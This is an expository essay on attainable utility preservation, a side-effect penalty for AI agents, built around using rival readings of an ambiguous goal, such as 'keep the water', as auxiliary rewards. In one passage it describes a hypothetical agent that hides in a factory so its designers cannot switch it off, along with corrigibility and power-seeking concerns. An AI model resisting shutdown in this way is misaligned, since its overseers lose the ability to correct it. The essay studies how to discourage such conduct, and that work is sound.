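# Attainable utility preservation with rival readings of a goal as the auxiliary rewards

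## A goal that can be read in several ways, and a penalty meant to keep them all achievable

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is a method for limiting the damage that an artificial agent does while it pursues a goal that may be wrong or incomplete. The agent works towards its goal but is penalized for any action that changes how well it could pursue a set of other goals. Alexander Turner, then a graduate student at Oregon State University, proposed the method in a forum post in 2018. He and his co-authors mostly used random goals for this set. But a designer can also choose them, and when an instruction has several interpretations, the obvious choice is to include the rival interpretations, so that an agent acting on one does not ruin its chances of satisfying another.

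AUP grew out of research on side effects. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, defined a side effect as an impact on the environment that is unnecessary for achieving the agent's objective. Her example is a robot that crosses a room and breaks a vase it could have walked around.

### States, actions and attainable utility

AUP's definitions come from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns to act by collecting numerical rewards. The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states (the situations the world can be in), a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state after each action, a reward function and a discount factor.

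A robot in a corridor of four squares, numbered from the left, can serve as an example. The state is the square the robot stands on. The actions are to step left, step right or stay put. Staying put is the no-op, or doing nothing, and AUP compares every other action with it. The reward function gives the robot 1 for each time step it spends on square 4 and 0 elsewhere. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward counts for 0.9 times as much if it arrives one step later and 0.81 times as much if it arrives two steps later.

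A robot that starts on square 4 and stays there collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ..., which adds up to 10. From square 3 it first has to move there, so the best it can do is 9. From square 2 the best is 8.1. These numbers are attainable utilities, meaning the highest expected discounted reward the agent could get from its current state under a given reward function. A Q-value is the attainable utility after taking a given action in a given state. On square 2, stepping right has a Q-value of 8.1 and staying put has a Q-value of 7.29, because waiting delays all the reward by one step.

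Every reward function has Q-values, including those nobody has asked the robot to pursue. Suppose a second reward function pays for standing on square 1. On square 2, the no-op then has a Q-value of 8.1 and stepping right has one of 7.29. Stepping right slightly reduces the robot's ability to pursue the second goal, since it would have to walk back. If a door between squares 2 and 3 locks behind the robot, the Q-value of stepping right drops to 0 for the second goal but stays the same for the first. A robot that considers only its own reward will therefore walk through the door without detecting the loss.

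*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) treats a reward function as a goal but warns that this convention can mislead. In many training methods, reward is better understood as a signal that reinforces whatever computation led to it, so an agent trained on a reward may not end up pursuing that reward. AUP changes the reward function, so it doesn't help against an agent that has learned some other goal during training.

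### How one goal comes to have several readings

The corridor goal has a single meaning because the designer specified every detail of the corridor. Instructions to real systems are rarely that complete. A reading is one possible interpretation of an underspecified goal, written as a reward function. A goal can have several readings because the designer left something out, or because the agent's model of the world changed after the designer wrote it.

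A goal can often be read in several ways because it leaves something out. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) calls a request underspecified when the request and its context together do not determine which sequence of actions the user intended. The same sentence can therefore be clear in one setting and ambiguous in another. An agent that acts on one interpretation is making an assumption about what the user wanted, and if that assumption is false, the action may well be wrong too.

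Current agents mostly act even when their instructions are unclear. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) reports tests in which coding agents received instructions for running software systems, with varying amounts left open. The agents acted in 72.3% of runs when the intent was clear and in 58.5% when it was least clear. These pooled figures are skewed towards one combination of tool and model that acted in 83.0% of its runs, but even the most cautious system acted in 36.4% of runs at the least clear level. The agents responded to gaps in the instructions but hardly at all to the possible damage, acting in 65.5% of runs when it was limited and in 64.0% when the operation was broad or irreversible. AUP is a proposal for making agents sensitive to possible damage, since its penalty grows with what an action puts out of reach.

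A goal can also lose its meaning when the agent's picture of the world changes. An agent's ontology is the set of things and states its world model uses to describe the world. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) called it an ontological crisis when an agent keeps its old goal but adopts a new world model that lacks the terms in which the goal was defined. He imagines an agent whose world model is based on classical physics and whose goal is to hold a region of space at a certain temperature, which its designer has defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear in the model at all. Until something translates the goal into the new terms, the agent cannot judge which futures are better for it.

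His other example is a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four squares and aims to stand at the right-hand end, then finds out there are five. Most people would say it should now stand on the fifth square. De Blanc allows, "stretching plausibility a bit", that it might instead stand one step short of the end, since the corridor turned out longer than expected. So even this toy goal, which had one reading before the discovery, now has two. De Blanc proposes using the structure of the two models to compute a translation between them, and he calls his method ad hoc.

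Defining the goal over the agent's sensory inputs avoids an ontological crisis altogether, because the set of possible inputs stays the same whatever the agent believes about their causes. De Blanc rejects this because people who build an agent care about what it does to the world, and a signal inside the agent is only a stand-in for that, one the agent may learn to manipulate. The same objection matters for everything AUP tries to protect. People can have ontological crises too. LessWrong's wiki entry *ontological crisis* gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God and finds that motives built on the old view of life have become obsolete or even senseless.

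When a user has merely left something out of a goal, the answer usually exists and someone can ask for it, but after an ontological crisis there may be no answer yet. The designer who wrote "temperature" had never considered a world without atoms, and may need time to decide what the word should now cover.

### The bucket beside the pool

*Reversible changes* (Armstrong, 2019), part of the debate over AUP, describes a robot that has to reach a destination and can get there by wading through a shallow pool. In front of the pool stands a bucket of water whose balance of salts differs slightly from the pool's. The fastest route is to run straight through, kicking the bucket into the pool on the way. Whether the robot could reverse this depends on what people care about. If the bucket held ordinary water, they might care only about the rough quantity, and the robot could easily refill the bucket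 from the pool. If the water was balanced for an industrial process, they might care about the exact balance of salts, which the robot could restore only with a lot of difficult work. If the water came from the last bath of someone's late husband, they might care about the particular molecules, and the robot could not reverse the change.

A slightly adapted version makes the rival readings explicit. The robot must get to the far side of the pool, and its owner has also told it to "keep the water". It can take a short cut by kicking the bucket into the pool, or it can take the longer way round. The owner might want a full bucket of any water (reading A) or this particular water (reading B). Once the bucket's contents have mixed with the pool, the robot can never satisfy reading B, but it can still satisfy reading A by walking a few steps and refilling the bucket.

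The instruction may have been ambiguous from the start because the owner never thought about shortcuts. Or the robot's world model may once have distinguished only full buckets from empty ones, so "keep the water" had a single meaning. Once a later model includes salts and molecules, several different states fit those words, and the robot has to act on an ambiguous instruction even though neither the bucket nor the owner has changed.

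### Paying for changes in what remains possible

Under AUP, the robot keeps its main task, which is defined by the primary reward, the reward function the agent is currently told to pursue. Here, that function rewards reaching the far side. The designer also supplies an auxiliary set, the other reward functions whose attainability the penalty protects. For each action, the agent compares its Q-value under every auxiliary reward with the Q-value of the no-op, and the AUP penalty is the sum of the absolute differences. The agent scales this penalty, multiplies it by the penalty strength (λ), and subtracts the result from its primary reward. The penalty discourages actions without forbidding them, so a robot with a sufficiently urgent errand will still kick over the bucket.

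If the auxiliary set contains readings A and B, kicking the bucket changes the attainable utility of A slightly and that of B drastically. Walking round it changes both much less. The robot only has to notice that kicking the bucket closes off B and walking round leaves it open, so it does not need to find out which reading the owner had in mind.

The formal version appeared in *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019). The paper assumes that designers seldom get a reward function right the first time, and it describes setting goals as a game played over many rounds. In each round, the designers give the agent a reward function, the agent works out and follows the behaviour that maximises it, and the designers correct the function after seeing what goes wrong. The paper measures performance by regret, which is how far the agent falls short, over the whole game, of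 the best it could have done by the correctly specified reward function.

On this view, a mistake is much worse if it limits what the agent can do later. A factory robot that goes to the wrong place wastes an afternoon, and the designers fix the reward. But if it breaks expensive equipment, it may also do badly in later rounds, because the corrected reward may require that equipment. So the agent should preserve its ability to do whatever the designers eventually ask, even before it knows what that will be.

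The designers must also be able to make the correction, so AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses, even though getting better at the right goal is not a problem in itself. Turner and colleagues give the example of an agent that expects its designers to switch it off if it does nothing. Once off, it could achieve no goals, so hiding somewhere in the factory would increase its attainable utility for every goal. A penalty on losses alone would allow this, whereas a penalty on change in either direction discourages it.

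All of this depends on the designers returning to correct the agent. Turner agreed on AXRP (2021) that AUP presupposes some degree of corrigibility, meaning that people can correct the agent and it does not get in their way. Without that, he said, the agent keeps doing the imperfect thing forever, perhaps in a more modest form. He had also lost enthusiasm for making very powerful systems safe by limiting their impact, partly because competing firms would each be tempted to allow a little more impact. In 2022 he and his co-authors formalised the repeated game as the delayed specification game, in which the agent acts under uncertainty about its goal until the true goal is revealed. The best behaviour in that game balances the reward expected now against the ability to achieve a range of goals later.

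When the auxiliary rewards are readings of a goal, this dependence means that the owner of the bucket must eventually say which water she meant. If she never does, the agent has walked farther to keep both readings open for no benefit. After an ontological crisis the wait may be long, for the reason given above, and the penalty keeps reducing the agent's reward in the meantime.

### Readings in place of random goals

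The agents in the 2019 paper knew surprisingly little about the goals they were protecting. In each trial, Turner and colleagues drew the auxiliary rewards at random, by default 30 functions that each gave every state a number between 0 and 1. They tested the agents in gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds made of squares. In one of these, the direct path to the goal pushes a crate into a corner where it can't be retrieved. An ordinary learning agent took that path. The AUP agent reached the goal without trapping the crate, and in these tests as few as five random auxiliary rewards were enough. Turner and colleagues did not assume that the auxiliary set contained the correct reward function, but the method still tended to preserve the agent's ability to optimise it.

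The explanation is that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals are correlated. A dead agent can't achieve any goal, and a faster one can achieve most goals better. Turner said on AXRP that when he wrote the 2019 paper, he had intuitions like this but no formal account of why random goals would be related to the side effects people mind. He wrote his next paper to find one.

Readings of the goal carry information about what the owner may want. If the true goal is among the readings in the auxiliary set, the penalty protects it directly and does not have to rely on its resemblance to randomly drawn goals. But someone has to write the readings down, and the 2019 paper was designed to avoid that need. The paper warns, in discussing earlier methods, that designers may be unable to specify all the relevant constraints, or even a reasonable set of candidate reward functions. A designer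 who fills the auxiliary set with readings takes on a version of that task. It may be easier, since an instruction such as "keep the water" narrows the field considerably, but a reading that nobody thought of is protected only by its chance resemblance to the others, as it would be with random goals, and the set is smaller and less varied.

Turner and colleagues came closest to using chosen goals as auxiliary rewards in a speculation at the end of their paper. An agent would learn to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets, and its designers would later give it a more ambitious task with those three skills as the auxiliary set. The agent would then be penalized for disturbing vases, making messes or interfering with the equipment. These are separate tasks rather than competing interpretations of one instruction, and the paper does not test the idea. The agents in the 2022 experiments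 again had uniformly random auxiliary rewards.

Later work has not settled on one kind of auxiliary goal either. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses an AUP-type penalty as part of a larger design. Its auxiliary rewards can include a plain check that the off switch still works, but its proofs require only that the auxiliary goals be diverse enough. When the auxiliary goals are rival readings, the choice is essential. A set containing only reading A, "any water will do", would penalize kicking the bucket only slightly, however many copies of that reading the designer included.

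## Turning rival readings into reward functions

AUP compares Q-values, which an agent can compute only for a reward function, so each reading has to become a reward function before it can join the auxiliary set. This means giving a number to every state in the agent's current world model. Suppose the model used by the robot beside the pool has three states for the bucket: full of the original water, full of other water, and empty. Under reading A, any water will do, so the states get 1, 1 and 0. Under reading B, only the original water counts, so they get 1, 0 and 0.

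Turning these readings into reward functions was easy because somebody had already thought of both, and the model already separated the states on which they differ. After an ontological crisis, both conditions may fail, and the agent may have reward values only for states it no longer uses.

### Carrying a goal from an old model to a new one

De Blanc worked out his translation method for models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives a sensor signal. A matrix for each action gives the probabilities of moving between states, and a single matrix for all actions gives the probability of each signal in the new state. The agent has an old model, whose states have utilities, and a new model, whose states have none. Both models have the same possible actions and signals.

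The method looks for a translation, φ, from the new states to the old ones, because only the old states have utilities. The agent then gives each new state the utility of the old state it corresponds to. This correspondence can be uncertain. If φ sends a new state to each of two old states with probability 0.5, the new state gets the average of their utilities.

A good φ lets us use each model to reproduce the other's predictions, and checking this takes a second translation, ψ, from old states to new ones. If we translate a state in the new model into the old model with φ, use the old model to predict what an action will do, and translate the prediction back with ψ, the result should match the new model's direct prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and corresponding states should lead to the same sensor signals. The names of the states make no difference.

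The method measures each mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as one becomes a worse approximation of the other. Let T be the transition matrix for an action and A the signal matrix, with 0 marking the old model and 1 the new. The search then minimises

sum over actions of [ D(T₁ ‖ ψT₀φ) + D(T₀ ‖ φT₁ψ) ] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

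The paper's printed formula includes an extra matrix of the wrong size in the two signal terms, but its description in words gives them in this form. A simple program starts from random translations and keeps making small changes that lower the total until it can find no more such changes.

De Blanc tried this on the corridor that turns out to have five squares instead of four. The agent can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. In the best of ten runs, φ mapped new squares 1, 2, 4 and 5 to old squares 1, 2, 3 and 4 with near certainty. It split the middle square between old squares 2 and 3, with probabilities 0.503 and 0.496. The old goal gave 1 to the right end and 0 to every other square, and the translated goal does the same in the longer corridor.

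### Several translations, several readings

The program found several local optima, meaning translations that no small change would improve, and de Blanc kept the best one. A designer filling an auxiliary set has reason to also keep the others that score almost as well. Each translation turns the old goal into a different candidate reward function over the new states, and the method gives little reason to prefer one over another with nearly the same score.

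This produces rival readings of the middle square. Suppose the old goal had been to stand in the right-hand half of the corridor, on square 3 or 4. In a corridor of five squares, it is unclear whether the middle one belongs to the right-hand half. One translation could treat it as old square 2, which earns 0. The mirror image of that translation treats it as old square 3, which earns 1. The two translations have exactly the same total, because swapping left and right leaves the corridor and the sensors unchanged. The best translation that de Blanc found blends them and gives the middle square 0.496.

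The blend is a poor substitute for the two separate readings because the owner meant one or the other, and neither makes the middle square half as good. Suppose the robot is on the middle square and an action would trap it there permanently. With a discount factor of 0.9, the strict reading's attainable utility would fall from 9 to 0, but the blend's would fall only from about 9.5 to about 5. A set containing both readings would register the full loss of 9.

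Translation can miss a reading, though, as the bucket example shows. Suppose the robot's old model had only a full bucket and an empty one, and its new model has the three states above. Any sensible φ maps both full states to the old "full", which yields reading A. To yield reading B, φ would have to map a bucket of other water to the old "empty". The old model would then predict that the bucket looks empty when it looks full, and the divergence for that signal would be infinite. The old model doesn't represent the owner's remaining attachment to the original water, so a translation faithful to that model cannot recover it.

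De Blanc also says that the method becomes intractable for large models. He closes by suggesting another approach, in which the designer gives utilities to only some states of a single model and the agent extends them to the rest. Several lines of research have since tried to find the possible ways of extending them.

### Inferring what the designer might have meant

An agent can treat a designer's reward function as evidence about what the designer wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) assumes that a designer picks a reward function, the proxy, because it produces good behaviour in the training environment the designer had in mind. The agent starts with a prior probability for each possible true reward function. It then works out how the proxy would make a robot behave in that environment, and raises the probability of every possible true reward function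 that gives this behaviour a high score. The result is a posterior distribution over true reward functions, from which the agent can draw samples.

In their test, a gridworld called Lavaland, the designer wrote a reward for dirt, grass and targets but did not consider lava. The training map had no lava, so any weight on lava would have led to the same behaviour there, and the posterior over that weight stayed broad. On a test map with 5% lava, the agent planned for the worst case among its sampled rewards and avoided the lava.

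The same reasoning can generate both readings of "keep the water". Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of two features, one for a full bucket and one for a bucket holding the original water, and the owner writes a proxy with weights 1 and 0. If nobody ever changed the water in the training environment, the two features always agreed there, so weights of 0 and 1 would have led to the same behaviour. If the prior also favours neither, readings A and B are equally likely under the posterior. But weights of 2 and −1 would have led to the same behaviour too, and only the prior can rule out readings like this one, in which the owner would rather have different water.

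Samples from this posterior could serve directly as auxiliary rewards, with probabilities attached. AUP would not plan for the worst case among them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that worst-case planning makes an agent avoid unfamiliar good things, such as a giant pot of gold, along with bad ones. The drawback is that the inference takes a lot of computation, because it involves solving planning problems repeatedly.

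A designer can also narrow the posterior by writing more proxies. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) combines several proxies, each written for its own environment, into one posterior. If the bucket's owner wrote one reward for the garden and another for a laboratory where the salts matter, the agent could learn from both.

### Training models to disagree

Inverse reward design needs a list of features. Other methods instead learn the readings from labelled examples, which is one form of what Stuart Armstrong, of the company Aligned AI, calls concept extrapolation. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), which Armstrong co-wrote, defines it as taking a concept, feature or goal from one context and extending it safely to a more general one. The introduction to AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) includes an example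 close to an ontological crisis, in which an AI has a concept of mass and then learns that the world obeys special relativity.

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) starts from photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. A program could sort these perfectly by animal or by background, and the photographs give no reason to prefer either. Ordinary training picks the most salient feature, and training several models separately doesn't solve the problem because they all lean towards the same simple answer. Lee, Yao and Finn therefore train one network with several output heads. Every head must label the training photographs correctly, but on a set of new, unlabelled photographs the heads' answers must be close to statistically independent of one another. Disagreement alone would not be enough, because a head that always gave the opposite answer to another would rely on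 the same feature.

A person then labels a few of the photographs on which the heads disagree most, such as a cow in the desert, and the method keeps the most accurate head. In experiments where the two features always coincided in training, this method did better with 4 labels than two rival methods did with 128. An auxiliary set would use all the heads, before the labels narrow them to one.

*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) argues that requiring independence assumes the features in the new data are unrelated. In its method, the designer instead sets a minimum for how often the concepts differ. Training then pushes the heads to disagree confidently on that share of the examples, choosing the ones where they already disagree most. The method was tested on six image and text datasets in which two concepts coincided completely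 in training. With the minimum set at 10%, it beat the other methods when the concepts differed in 10% of new examples. With the minimum at 50%, it was the best whenever the concepts differed in at least half of new examples, but it did badly below that. A designer who sets the minimum too high may therefore get readings that differ in the wrong places.

*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) explains that diversification methods look for several hypotheses in the hope that one will work on unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution (OOD), data. It reports that the results depend heavily on the unlabelled data and the learning algorithm used. On two standard image datasets, using the second-best algorithm lowered accuracy by up to 20 percentage points, and adding more hypotheses did not fix the problem. A larger set of auxiliary rewards from the same source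 may therefore still lack the reading that matters.

All these experiments concern classifiers, and nobody ran an agent on the results. A head could become a reading if it judged states of the agent's world model and gave a reward of 1 wherever it judged the goal to be met, but this is untested. In a comment on Armstrong (2021), *$100/$50 rewards for good references*, Oliver Daniels, later the lead author of the 2025 paper, discussed a video game in which the coin had always been at the right-hand end of the level. He thought it unclear whether an ordinary group of reward models would be diverse enough to learn both "go right" and "go to coin".

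### Asking what the person took for granted

People often leave a wish unstated because they think it will come true anyway. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, AAAI 2026) gives the example of a tourist who asks the way to an art museum. She does not know that there is a metro, so she expects to cross a river and walk through the city centre, which she wants to see. A robot that sends her by metro follows her instruction, but she misses the city centre.

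The method looks for bottleneck states, which a person must pass through on every route to the goal according to the person's own model of the world. The robot doesn't know that model, so it considers a set of possible ones. This set may be infinite, but the method treats each possible outcome of a chance event as a separate action, which leaves a finite number of models to examine. For each model, it tests a state by giving a visit there a penalty larger than the reward for reaching the goal. If the best plan from the start still has positive value, some route avoids the state, so the state is not a bottleneck. The candidate subgoals are the bottlenecks from all the models.

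The robot then asks the person about these candidates, starting with those it cannot reach in its own model. In simulated mazes with 64 states, it needed 3.2 questions on average, compared with 11.6 when it asked about every bottleneck. However, it took about five minutes to work out what to ask. In another layout with the same number of states, the method saved no questions.

For AUP, each candidate could give a reading, such as "reach the museum after crossing the river". A designer who cannot ask the tourist right away could keep these readings in the auxiliary set until she answers. This source of readings has an advantage over the others because it starts from a cause of misunderstanding, the difference between what the person believes and what the robot knows. It does not help when the person's wish is unrelated to a supposedly unavoidable stop. For example, the owner of the bucket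 left her husband out of the instruction, but not because she thought every route led past him.

### Lists that people write

Some readings can come only from people. A friend of the owner might immediately mention that the water comes from someone's last bath, which a designer could not learn by analyzing the robot's sensors or the owner's reward function. The designer can ask several people what "keep the water" could mean and write down each answer.

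The designer has to collect the answers in a way that preserves disagreements, because the auxiliary set depends on them. If nine people say that any water will do and one says that only this water will, a majority vote leaves only reading A in the set. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) criticise the common practice in AI development of merging people's labels into a single verdict, which erases their disagreements, and describe newer approaches that preserve them.

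The designer must also understand the states she assigns rewards to. De Blanc notes that a programmer usually understands a world model she designed but may not understand one the agent learned from experience. If she doesn't, she needs another method, such as a trained classifier, to turn a plain-English list of readings into reward functions.

### States, sensor readings or beliefs

A reading can assign its numbers to states of the world, to the agent's sensory inputs or to its beliefs. States are the natural choice because the owner cares about the water itself. But if a reading depends on how something came about, the state has to include some history. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses reward functions that depend only on the outcome. Such a function cannot express "the water may evaporate, but don't spill it" if evaporation and spilling leave the same empty bucket.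 Tulli and colleagues handle a similar problem by adding to each state a record of which subgoals the robot has visited, so the reward can depend on whether the tourist saw the river.

Defining a goal over sensory inputs, as Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI does, avoids ontological crises but doesn't distinguish the two readings of the bucket. The full bucket looks the same on camera whether or not the water is original, so readings A and B are identical over camera images.

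Raw inputs can still be useful for building a reading about the world. In a harder version of Lavaland, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the robot 50 raw measurements of each square and no label for lava. The robot did about as well as with labelled terrain when the designer defined the proxy reward directly on the measurements. All the methods did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The classifier had no category for lava, so it could label lava as target before the robot reasoned about rewards.

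Beliefs come in when the agent can't be sure what state the world is in. Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* contains a version of AUP for this situation. Its auxiliary functions still assign numbers between 0 and 1 to states of the world, but the agent averages each one over its current belief. For k auxiliary functions u, with belief b before the action and b′ afterwards, the penalty is

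(1/k) × the sum over u of | average of u under b − average of u under b′ |

If the robot is 80% sure that the bucket holds the original water, reading B has a value of 0.8 before the robot acts. Kicking the bucket reduces this value to 0, so the robot can weigh the loss without testing the water.

Nayebi's penalty compares the value of each auxiliary function in the present state, while the 2019 version compares Q-values, and this makes a large difference for the bucket. Suppose the robot is sure that the water is original, and that after a kick the bucket stands empty for three steps before the robot can refill it. With a discount factor of 0.9, the kick lowers the attainable utility of reading A from 10 to about 7.6 and that of reading B from 10 to 1. Nayebi's formula gives both readings a loss of 1, since the bucket is empty either way, even though the robot can repair the loss under reading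 A. A designer can correct this by writing the readings in terms of what is still possible, for example "the robot can still fill the bucket with the original water". Nayebi's auxiliary function for the off switch is similar, since it equals 1 in a state where a human's command would switch the agent off.

The robot may also incur a penalty just for learning something, because the belief b′ includes information from the human's reply to the action. If the owner's answer makes the robot more confident that the water is original, the average for reading B rises even though nothing has happened to the water.

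### When the model has only one kind of water

Now suppose the robot's model records only whether the bucket is full or empty, not which water is in it. Reading B needs one number for a bucket of original water and another for a bucket of other water, but this model treats them as the same state, and a reward function gives each state one number. If the designer gives the full bucket 1, reading B becomes identical to reading A. Giving it 0.5 only halves reading B's Q-values. With a reward of 1, a kick appears to lower the Q-values for both readings from 10 to about 7.6, whereas in the richer model one of them fell to 1. Before any scaling, the total penalty drops from about 11.4 to 4.9, and what remains is entirely for having to refill the bucket. The penalty no longer protects anything that matters only under reading B.

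The methods for generating candidates have the same problem. Tulli and colleagues let the person and the robot disagree about how states change but give both the same set of states, so a distinction that only the person draws can never become a candidate. Lee and colleagues treat two functions as the same if they agree on all the unlabelled examples, so if none of those examples shows a refilled bucket, readings A and B count as one function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that their method cannot be expected to work unless the prior includes a reasonable approximation of the true reward. In their example, a Lavaland describes terrain only by its colour values, and probably no weighted sum of those values would come close to what the designer wants. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes only that the agent can do approximate Bayesian inference over the possible rewards. This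 allows richer sets of rewards, but someone still has to choose the set and the features used to build it.

A designer who suspects the problem can sometimes add a crude distinction without having the robot model the water's chemistry. One extra bit of memory can record whether the bucket has been empty at any time since the owner gave the instruction, which doubles the number of bucket states. Reading B can then give a reward of 1 only while the bucket is full and has not been empty since then. The effect of a kick now looks permanent, as it should, but this reward doesn't detect a robot topping up the bucket with pool water. The extra bit also helps only a designer who has already imagined something like reading B.

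Improving the model after the robot has acted may be too late. Suppose the robot kicks the bucket on Monday, when its model has only one kind of water, and learns about salts and molecules on Tuesday. The designer can now write reading B correctly and add it to the auxiliary set. But the original water has already mixed with the pool, so the attainable utility of reading B is 0 whatever the robot does. Every action then has the same Q-value under reading B as the no-op, so reading B adds nothing to the penalty.

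## Which readings the auxiliary set has to contain

Random goals spare the designer the work of finding readings, and they did well in the published tests of AUP, so she needs a good reason to use readings instead.

### What random goals protect

Random goals help because an agent's abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together. Turner and colleagues point out that reading a paper leaves less time for learning woodworking, and that someone who goes hiking can't reach the airport as quickly. In their imaginary factory, spilled paint interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor, and the correct goal, which nobody has written down yet, may well be one of them.

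Five random rewards were enough in the 2019 gridworlds, which supports this. If the attainable utilities of different goals were unrelated, we would expect to draw an enormous number of rewards before finding one that amounted to "don't have side effects". In the game SafeLife, a later and larger test, a single random reward was enough.

Random rewards easily detect a shutdown, because it greatly reduces the robot's attainable utility. Suppose a robot can reach 1,000 different states and remain in any of them, and a random goal gives each state a reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If the robot is so patient that travel time hardly matters, its attainable utility per step is the reward of the best state it can reach, which averages 0.999. If someone switches the robot off, it is stuck in one state, and the average falls to 0.5.

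Suppose that the bucket holds the original water in 500 of the 1,000 states, and that kicking it puts all of these out of reach. For a random goal, the best of the other 500 states is still worth 0.998 on average. The kick therefore lowers a random goal's attainable utility by only about 0.001 on average, a five-hundredth of the drop from a shutdown, because there is nearly always another state almost as good. Under reading B, the same kick lowers attainable utility from 1 to 0. Drawing more random goals doesn't help, since each has the same small expected loss. In the crate level of the 2019 tests, the world was much smaller and the safe route only slightly longer, so even a small penalty could make the agent choose the safe route.

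Random goals also depend on how the designer chooses to describe the world. On AXRP, the host, Daniel Filan, suggested that in a world with an atmosphere of countless particles, people would recognise side effects on its temperature and pressure, but not on the position of every molecule. Turner replied that auxiliary goals should be similar in type to the goal the designer wants, which probably divides the world into objects and features. He expected goals in the same format as the primary reward to work fairly well. He also agreed that the designer has to choose the level of objects at which rewards describe the world, at least when the aim is a robot that doesn't break things.

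So even a random set contains some information about what people care about. Turner's advice is hard to follow with rival readings, because A and B differ on the level at which the goal describes the water. It is harder still to follow after an ontological crisis, because the format of the primary reward uses terms that the new world model lacks.

### The dispute over the bucket

Armstrong published the bucket example in August 2019 to argue that low-impact methods, and several other approaches to controlling AI, need a partial definition of human preferences. He added a note to the post arguing that a cautious robot should not simply leave every bucket alone. Almost any action has a large and irreversible effect on some goal, so a robot that avoided all such effects would do nothing. The robot must be able to kick the bucket when people don't care about the contents and the kick achieves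 something valuable. He concluded that kicking may be forbidden, allowed or required, and that only human preferences determine which.

Turner objected in the comments that this was the wrong way to frame the problem. He agreed that it is very hard to infer from the world what it would mean to affect people as little as possible, but said AUP doesn't try to. Armstrong answered with Turner's own example of random goals in a world of blocks. In the bucket example, a random draw may or may not include goals that depend on the salts or the exact molecules. The robot may therefore protect a bucket when kicking it would be fine, or kick one it should have protected.

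Turner replied that a reasonably farsighted robot would walk round, because the kick disturbs its ability to pursue most goals, and that there was no real risk in not kicking. He added that when the agent can't observe the full state, AUP uses rewards over sensory inputs, so nobody needs to think about molecules or ontologies. He cares that the agent does not "catastrophically reappropriate our power", so people can still get it to do what they want. Armstrong conceded that walking round does no harm in this setup, but said that in other situations the robot has to kick the equivalent of the bucket.

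The third participant, "Vika", was Victoria Krakovna. She called the discussion of molecules a distraction and restated Armstrong's objection as two cases. If the designer uses information about human preferences to pick the auxiliary goals, Turner and Armstrong should agree. If not, the penalty depends on a description of the world that may leave out the difference people care about. A description is adequate only if it separates any two states that the true reward function treats differently. A designer without access to that function can't be sure that a description is adequate, so the penalty for kicking a precious bucket may equal the penalty for kicking a worthless one. Armstrong called this an excellent summary. Turner called it cogent, but said they disagreed more deeply about what needs to be done.

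Armstrong is right about any penalty that depends only on the robot, the pool and the water. Two worlds can match in all these respects and differ only in whether the owner's husband took his last bath in that water. The kick then gets the same penalty in both worlds, although the robot should act differently. His warning that the robot would end up doing nothing is less of a problem for AUP, which protects a limited set of goals and penalizes harm instead of forbidding it.

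Turner's reply does not answer this. A robot that walks round both ordinary water and the bathwater hasn't told them apart, and if the errand becomes urgent enough it will kick either. The owner could still correct the robot, but she couldn't get the water back. Rewards over sensory inputs don't help either, since both kinds of water look the same on camera. Turner's position is stronger if the main danger is an agent that takes control away from people, because we can recognise that without knowing what makes the bathwater different.

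Krakovna shows that a penalty without information about values is not guaranteed to work, though it may. On AXRP in 2021, she said that an impact measure probably can't be both value-agnostic and useful, a view she credited to the researcher Rohin Shah. She also acknowledged the worry that a measure that needs human preferences may be no easier to build than a system that learns those preferences in general. She wasn't certain about this, but thought a separate low-impact term might at least make the overall reward easier to interpret.

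An auxiliary set of readings belongs to the first of Krakovna's two cases, and it needs less information than a full account of the owner's values. Armstrong similarly said that only some human preferences are necessary, because people with very different values can agree on what counts as low impact. A neighbour who would pour the bathwater away himself can still understand that the owner might want to keep it, and that is enough for him to add reading B to the list without knowing whether it is the right one.

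Two other commenters tried to do without preferences. Michael Cohen suggested that random goals would account for the effort of undoing the damage. If some goals need a certain salt mixture, spilling it lowers their attainable utility by an amount that roughly reflects the effort of making it again. Suppose a goal gives a reward of 1 for each step in which the bucket holds the right mixture, with a discount factor of 0.9. If the robot can replace the mixture in three steps, the kick lowers this goal's attainable utility by about 2.4 out of 10. If replacement takes 20 steps, the loss is about 7.9. Mixtures that are harder to replace would therefore get more protection, though Cohen said he was very unsure that AUP works this way.

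Donald Hobson proposed judging differences by their physical consequences. If slightly different water would make a nuclear reactor explode, the robot should leave the bucket alone, and even a crude measure, such as the amount of energy involved, would detect this. Both proposals can handle the salts because the salts matter to something else in the world. But no factory or reactor depends on the husband's bathwater, so neither proposal would detect its value.

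### When the right reading is missing

A designer who chooses the readings can leave out the one the owner meant. The harm depends on how the missing reading relates to the others. Under the salt reading, C, the bucket must hold water with the right balance of salts. Any state that satisfies B also satisfies C, and any state that satisfies C also satisfies A. The same plan therefore yields at least as much reward under a looser reading as under a stricter one, so the looser reading's attainable utility is never lower. As long as B remains fully attainable, so do C and A, even if the designer left them out.

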